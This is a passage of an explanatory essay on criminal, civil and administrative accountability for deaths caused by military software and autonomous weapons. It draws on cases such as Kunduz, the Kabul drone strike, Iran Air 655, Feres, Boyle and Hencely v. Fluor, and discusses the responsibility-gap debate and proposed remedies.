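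| Involuntary manslaughter by negligence | The person caused a death through negligence that showed disregard for foreseeable consequences |
| War crime of attacking civilians | The person meant to attack civilians or, on some readings, recklessly ignored the risk |
| Command responsibility for a war crime | Subordinates committed the crime, and a commander who knew or should have known failed to prevent or punish it |

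Dereliction of duty is the charge that best fits failures to supervise machines, because people can commit it by failing to act. If standing orders at the air base told the sergeant to call the control tower about any silent track, and she had time to call, prosecutors could charge her. If she had only fifteen seconds and no such order, they would struggle to show what a careful sergeant would have done differently.

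Dereliction is hard to prove, even after many deaths. In 1994 American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. The only officer tried, Captain Jim Wang, had supervised controllers aboard a radar plane. A court-martial acquitted him.

In August 2017 sailors on the destroyer USS John S. McCain became confused about which touchscreen was steering the ship, and the ship turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore. Ten sailors died. The Navy announced charges including negligent homicide against the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, but he pleaded guilty only to dereliction of duty. He received a reprimand and lost some pay. Civilian investigators blamed poor oversight by the Navy, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures for the controls.

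Homicide charges also require prosecutors to connect one person's negligence to the death. That is harder when a programmer, a tester, a captain and an operator have each contributed, because each can argue that someone else's later choice was the real cause.

War crimes are harder still to prosecute. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, the international lawyer Marta Bo (2025) describes the difficulties with autonomous weapons systems (AWS) and targeting software. It may be unclear whether an attack caused by a software failure counts as the user's act. Crimes such as attacking civilians require direct intent, so an honest mistake about a target is usually a defense. Prosecutors must also show causation, which may be impossible if nobody can work out how the software reached its answer. Bo knew of no war crimes prosecution over such a system.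 She expects courts to look more at failures to supervise and at which risks people could foresee. A United Nations tribunal has accepted recklessness as enough to convict someone for attacks on civilians in the former Yugoslavia, but the federal War Crimes Act excludes deaths incidental to a lawful attack.

Command responsibility does not fill this gap, although Bo notes that many people treat it as a solution. It makes commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes, and a program cannot commit a crime. If the software made the error and no person broke the law, the commander had no crime to prevent. Prosecutors could still charge a commander over his own orders or neglect.

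### Why the services run two inquiries

After a serious accident, a service may run a safety inquiry and a legal inquiry with different people. The safety board tries to prevent another accident, often while other crews are still flying the same type of aircraft. It can promise witnesses that the service will not use their statements to discipline or sue them. This gives a mechanic who installed the wrong file good reason to admit it, which may help the board protect other crews.

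The legal inquiry collects evidence that commanders, prosecutors and claims officials can use. Its investigators have to warn suspects of their rights and take statements separately from the safety board. They may share physical evidence and recorded data with the board, but they may not see its confidential interviews. If they could, the lawyer for a mechanic who had spoken to the board could later argue that the Navy or Air Force had tricked the mechanic into confessing.

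Separating the two inquiries can make software faults harder for families to prove. A safety board can promise confidentiality to a manufacturer's engineers, who may know the most about a defect. In 1984 the Supreme Court allowed the Air Force to withhold statements made under such a promise from a company that wanted them for a lawsuit. A family that sues may therefore have to rediscover a fault that the service already understands. This is a reason to treat system logs as factual evidence, available to both inquiries from the start.

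When an air strike kills civilians, commanders usually order an administrative investigation. The investigating officer may come from outside the unit but still reports to the military, as happened after strikes in Kunduz and Kabul.

### Kunduz and Kabul

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and killed 42 people. The intended target was a government building the Taliban had seized. The gunship had taken off early, before the crew was fully briefed or the list of protected sites was loaded. A missile threat then pushed it away from its planned orbit. When the crew entered the target's coordinates, the aiming system pointed to an open field, so they looked for a nearby building that matched a verbal description and found the hospital.

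When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, its system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description. Shortly before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, where nobody recognized that they belonged to a protected site. MSF staff telephoned during the attack, but it continued.

Military investigators blamed human error, made worse by failures of procedure and equipment. They also found that some personnel had violated the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures that ranged from counseling to removal from command, but court-martialed no one. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. That doesn't explain why no one was charged with dereliction, which requires no intent to harm.

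The Kabul drone strike of August 29, 2021, led to even less punishment. Operators had followed a car for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing an attack for the Islamic State. The driver was an aid worker, and the missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of law. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time.

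In December 2021 the Pentagon decided to discipline nobody, saying the failures lay in procedures and not in any one person's misconduct. That may be fair to the drone crew, but it also spared the officials who had designed those procedures and approved the evidence needed for a strike. Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how people involved in targeting shift the blame. The staff officer blames pressure from the commander, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone can believe that someone else was at fault.

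### Suing the government

A government cannot be sued in its own courts unless it consents, a principle known as sovereign immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many kinds of negligence by federal employees, so someone hit by a careless Army driver in Ohio can sue. The Act's exceptions include claims over policy choices, such as how to design a helicopter, and claims "arising out of the combatant activities" of the armed forces in time of war.

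The combat exception blocked claims by relatives of people who died aboard Iran Air Flight 655, which the cruiser Vincennes shot down in 1988. In *Koohi v. United States*, Judge Reinhardt (1992) wrote for a federal appeals court that a "time of war" does not require a formal declaration. The exception applied whether the crew had acted carefully or carelessly, because it depends only on the kind of activity involved.

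Reinhardt gave three reasons for the exception. Congress did not want troops to hesitate in battle for fear of lawsuits. War harms so many innocent people that compensating only the victims of American negligence would make little sense. Few Americans would want to punish their troops for actions they took to save their own lives. The first reason is weaker for software written years before a battle, because a programmer who takes an extra week to check a function does not endanger sailors the way hesitating under fire would, although a late repair can leave crews exposed.

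Service members face a broader bar on suing the government. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court ruled on several claims, including one over a lieutenant who died in a barracks fire. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* describes the rule as barring claims for injuries from activity "incident to" military service. The Congressional Research Service's *The Feres Doctrine* calls it significantly more expansive than the combat exception because it also applies in peacetime. A military pilot's family cannot sue the government if the pilot dies in peacetime because a faulty maintenance program cleared a dangerous jet to fly.

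The courts give two main reasons for barring these lawsuits. First, the government already pays benefits to injured troops and to the families of the dead. Second, lawsuits would draw judges into military affairs "at the expense of military discipline and effectiveness," as the Supreme Court put it (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2021). The second reason is strongest when a soldier would have to cross-examine his own commander, and much weaker when a contractor's database lost the record of a part.

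Critics point out that the statute contains no such rule. On November 24, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to reconsider the Feres doctrine. Justice Sotomayor (2025) called Feres "a difficult decision to justify," and Justice Clarence Thomas dissented from the refusal to hear the case. The rule still affects about 1.33 million active-duty troops and 770,000 members of the National Guard and reserves, according to *The Feres Doctrine* (2026) by the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the rule. Congress can make exceptions, and in 2019 it let service members file administrative claims for malpractice in military hospitals.

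### Payments without a judgment

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. An injured state can demand an apology or reparation, but it may have no court to take the claim to. Victims' families depend on their government to pursue the claim.

Iran filed a case against the United States over Flight 655 at the International Court of Justice on May 17, 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, before the court had decided the case. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families without accepting legal liability. Relatives had lost in the American courts in 1992.

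The Pentagon can also make voluntary payments to civilians. After Kunduz, it paid families $6,000 for each person killed, paid each injured person $3,000, and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. Such payments are quick and require no proof of negligence, but families have no right to them. A soldier's family has stronger rights, including a $100,000 death gratuity and survivor benefits. Most troops also have life insurance through the government.

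### Suing the supplier

Injured people often sue the manufacturer because neither Feres nor sovereign immunity protects a private company. The manufacturer's main defense comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which a Marine pilot drowned after his helicopter crashed into the water. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the military's contract required one that opened outward.

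The Supreme Court decided that state law should not punish a company for building what the military had chosen. A supplier can block a claim over a design if it shows three things:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers it knew of and the government did not.

The defense usually fails for a standard commercial product, or when the specifications did not address the feature that caused the harm. The *Boyle* court gave the example of an air conditioner. If the military specifies only its cooling power, the maker can still obey a state law that requires a safety feature.

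The makers of Aegis won the Flight 655 case on broader grounds. Reinhardt held that they owed no duty of reasonable care to people the Navy used force against, so the combat exception blocked the claims. The relatives never got to try to prove that the system's design had contributed to the mistake. Other courts went further and blocked suits against contractors working under military command in combat zones, even when the contractors had allegedly disobeyed instructions.

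The Supreme Court rejected that last rule, six to three, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on April 22, 2026. In 2016 an Afghan employee of a Fluor subcontractor detonated a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, an Army specialist who confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. Army investigators mainly blamed Fluor, saying it had failed to supervise the man and had let him check out tools that he used to build the bomb. Hencely sued the company for negligence.

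The Supreme Court held that Hencely's suit against Fluor could proceed because the military had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct he sued over. A company has the *Boyle* defense when the government told it to do what caused the harm, not merely because it was working in a war zone. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Fluor was negligent.

The ruling shifts the question for software suppliers from where a failure happened to what the military approved. A commentator said in Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* that a contractor that wants the defense must now establish "a close link between the challenged conduct and a specific federal policy." The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) concludes that the ruling also invalidated similar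 rules in other federal appeals courts, but it does not list *Koohi* among them. Aegis's makers could still argue that the decision to fire was the Navy's own, but they would find it much harder to describe a coding error that nobody in the Navy knew about as a military decision.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, warned that such trials would put military judgments before state juries. Fluor planned to blame the Army, which had cleared the bomber to work at Bagram despite knowing about his past with the Taliban. Lawyers might therefore demand secret documents and question commanders. Alito also thought that companies might weigh a commander's needs against what a jury could decide years later. These are real problems, and Congress could reduce them by writing its own rules for such suits. But barring all such suits would also protect companies that ignored the military's instructions.

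### One defect and two deaths

Suppose the gun at the air base runs a private supplier's software. One of the supplier's engineers asks an AI tool to speed up the code that handles IFF replies. The new code discards any reply that arrives while the program is redrawing a track, and nobody reads the code before release. During fighting abroad, an Army helicopter returns to the base and replies to the gun's query, but the program discards the reply. The sergeant sees a hostile symbol and lets the gun fire. The Army pilot dies, and falling wreckage kills a farmer outside the fence.

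Prosecutors would have a weak case against the sergeant, who knew nothing of the defect, and a better one against an officer who had received reports of missing replies and put the gun in automatic mode without telling anyone. Military law generally does not apply to the engineer, a civilian in the United States. But if the company had falsely certified that someone had reviewed the code, the government could sue it for fraud and seek triple damages.

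The families' options differ:

| Claim | Pilot's family | Farmer's family |
|---|---|---|
| Against the government, in combat abroad | Feres bars it | The combat exception bars it |
| Against the government, if the same shot happened in training at home | Feres bars it | Possible, unless the negligence was a protected policy choice |
| Against the supplier | Possible if the military did not order or approve the defect | Possible on the same terms, perhaps under foreign law |
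| Payment without proof of fault | Death gratuity, insurance and survivor benefits | A voluntary payment, if officials approve one |

Both families would ask what the Army had specified. If the Army told the supplier to save computing power by ignoring late replies, and the supplier had warned the Army of the danger, *Boyle* would probably protect the supplier. If the specifications did not mention late replies, the code resembles the air conditioner. If the contract required a person to review the change and the supplier skipped the review, the case looks more like *Hencely*.

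The supplier might cite *Koohi* against the farmer's family and argue that it owed no duty of care to people in a combat zone. But Reinhardt's reasoning concerned enemy forces, people associated with them, and an aircraft the Navy had targeted, and nobody aimed at the farmer. The reasoning also gives the supplier little help against the pilot's family, because the gun was meant partly to protect American troops.

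The supplier could end up paying for the Army's mistakes as well as its own. Suppose a jury values the losses of the pilot's family at $5 million and thinks the Army was 80 percent at fault. In a state that divides payment by fault, the supplier might owe $1 million. In a state that makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss, it could owe all $5 million, because the family cannot collect from the Army. Alito raised this possibility for Fluor under South Carolina law. The risk gives suppliers a reason to test more carefully, and also to charge more or refuse the work.

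### The responsibility gap

In the air base example, people made traceable mistakes. Some philosophers think that learning machines will cause deaths for which there is no such mistake to find. Andreas Matthias made the general argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied a version of it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Together their arguments run as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
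2. A machine that learns from experience will sometimes act in ways that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control.
3. Neither the makers nor the users are responsible for those acts.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because it cannot suffer and nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Nobody is responsible for those acts.
6. It is wrong to fight a war with weapons whose killings nobody can answer for.
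7. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow argues that a programmer who has disclosed that the weapon may choose the wrong target has passed that risk to its users. He also argues that it would be unfair to blame the commander who sends the weapon into battle for the target it picks, because the commander does not determine that choice.

People can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't foresee exactly how it will turn out. A driver who closes her eyes on a busy street is to blame if she hits someone, even though she couldn't have known whom. An official who approves a weapon that confuses ambulances with trucks in one test out of 50 can foresee the kind of harm it will do, though not who will be harmed or when.

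The second premise is more plausible, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. The Patriot's broad classification criteria, the weight error in the General Atomics autopilot and the old database record at Minab all came from people, not from anything a machine had learned. The argument applies best when people carefully tested a learning system and used it within its limits, but it still made an error no reasonable test would have found. Perhaps nobody deserves punishment in that case, but the government could still explain the death, pay the family and withdraw the system.

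Institutions also create accountability gaps by choice. The Supreme Court created the Feres doctrine, and Congress wrote the combat exception. The Navy decided to hide the punishments after the Gettysburg shootdown. In the Kabul strike, people watched and interpreted the video and approved the attack, but nobody was punished. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Bo quotes, writes that the law of armed conflict has "a built-in accountability gap."

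Another legal scholar, Kevin Jon Heller, uses that fact to defend autonomous weapons. Soldiers already make honest mistakes that are not crimes, and ordinary missiles already malfunction. He argues that any gap autonomous weapons create matters only if it is larger than the existing one, and he expects the machines to misidentify fewer targets than people do. Bo replies that the existing gap is not inevitable and that the comparison is misleading. People choose the training data and the target descriptions, and the software then influences what other people decide. Few reliable statistics exist on how often human targeting goes wrong, and a machine's score on test data may not predict its performance in a new war.

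Heller is right that convicting a careful soldier for an honest mistake would be unjust. But even with fewer errors, a family would still not know which official accepted the risk of the remaining ones, and Bo's approach is better for identifying that person. She wants accountability to cover the whole system of people and machines, including programmers, data labelers, testers, legal reviewers, commanders and operators. Responsibility should depend on the control each of them had. She cites aviation research that found investigators kept blaming pilots even as automation took over more of the flying.

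Bo's account identifies the right people but does not explain how to divide fault among them. When enough people contribute to a failure, each person's share of the fault can become so small that nobody is held responsible. Bo herself warns that accountability could become so diffuse "that it is effectively erased."

### What different remedies would fix

Better logs would come first, because every other remedy depends on evidence. For the air base gun, the log should include the raw IFF replies, which could show within hours that the helicopter had answered. At one megabyte a second, a full day of logs would take about 86 gigabytes, but the hour around each shot would take only 3.6. Storage would therefore cost less than protecting the files from an enemy and keeping a copy outside the supplier's control. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons already calls for auditable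 technology, but a targeting database or a supply program may fall outside it.

Naming an owner for each risk would address the weakness in Bo's account. One official would sign for the test results, another for the settings and a third for the age of the target data. The Army's rules on risk acceptance already work somewhat like this. After an accident, an investigator could ask the owner what they knew and why they accepted the risk. Decisions would be slower, because people hesitate to sign. A service could assign the worst risks to junior officers with no power to reduce them, so an owner should have the authority and money to stop the work. Officers change jobs every few years, so each new owner would need to sign too.

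Designers need duties too, because many dangerous choices are made before an operator sees the system. The Department of War's software instruction, *DoWI 8430.01* (2026), keeps developers "fully accountable" for AI-generated code and requires a person to review safety-critical changes. Teams must also check all AI-generated code for logical errors and subtle bugs, and record any significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The government also remains responsible for the result.

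The review requirement could have saved both victims in the air base example, if the reviewer had understood how the code handled late replies. The lead of one Navy software team told GovCIO Media, in *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, that teams reject about 70 percent of AI-generated code before production, which suggests that the lead's team takes review seriously. The figure does not show how many faults remain in the other 30 percent. Reviewing code also takes skilled people's time, which reduces the savings from having AI write it.

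It is less clear what "fully accountable" means after someone dies. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reads the instruction as suggesting that personnel could be "on the hook if things go badly." But the instruction's paragraph on AI sets no penalty. A service member who skipped the review might face a dereliction charge, while a civilian employee might face discipline at work. For a supplier, much depends on whether the Pentagon writes the duty into the contract. If it does, the duty matters more under *Hencely*, because a company that skipped a required review could hardly claim that the military had told it to skip it.

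Independent investigators would help most when senior officers may share the blame. The Army investigated the attack at Bagram by a man the military had approved for work, and found a contractor primarily responsible. That finding may well be correct, but families would have more reason to trust it if it came from investigators outside the chain of command. Those investigators would need security clearances, technical staff and the power to demand records. Their work would also take up commanders' time during a war, and witnesses might tell them less than they would tell a safety board. Publishing the facts while keeping confidential interviews separate would preserve much of the benefit of both kinds of inquiry.

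Compensating families without requiring proof of fault would help them soonest. If families received $100,000 for each civilian killed, the same as a soldier's death gratuity, payments for the 42 deaths at Kunduz would have totaled $4.2 million instead of $252,000, still less than the Pentagon set aside to rebuild the hospital. For the more than 150 deaths at Minab, the total would exceed $15 million. Officials would still have to confirm who had died and whether American forces were responsible, which can be difficult in enemy territory.

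Automatic payments could also make it easier for the Pentagon to pay without finding the cause. Congress could prevent this by requiring a public explanation with every payment and charging the money to the command or program responsible. A supplier whose defect contributed could reimburse the government afterward, so the farmer's family would not have to wait for a court to decide whether the code or the Army was at fault.
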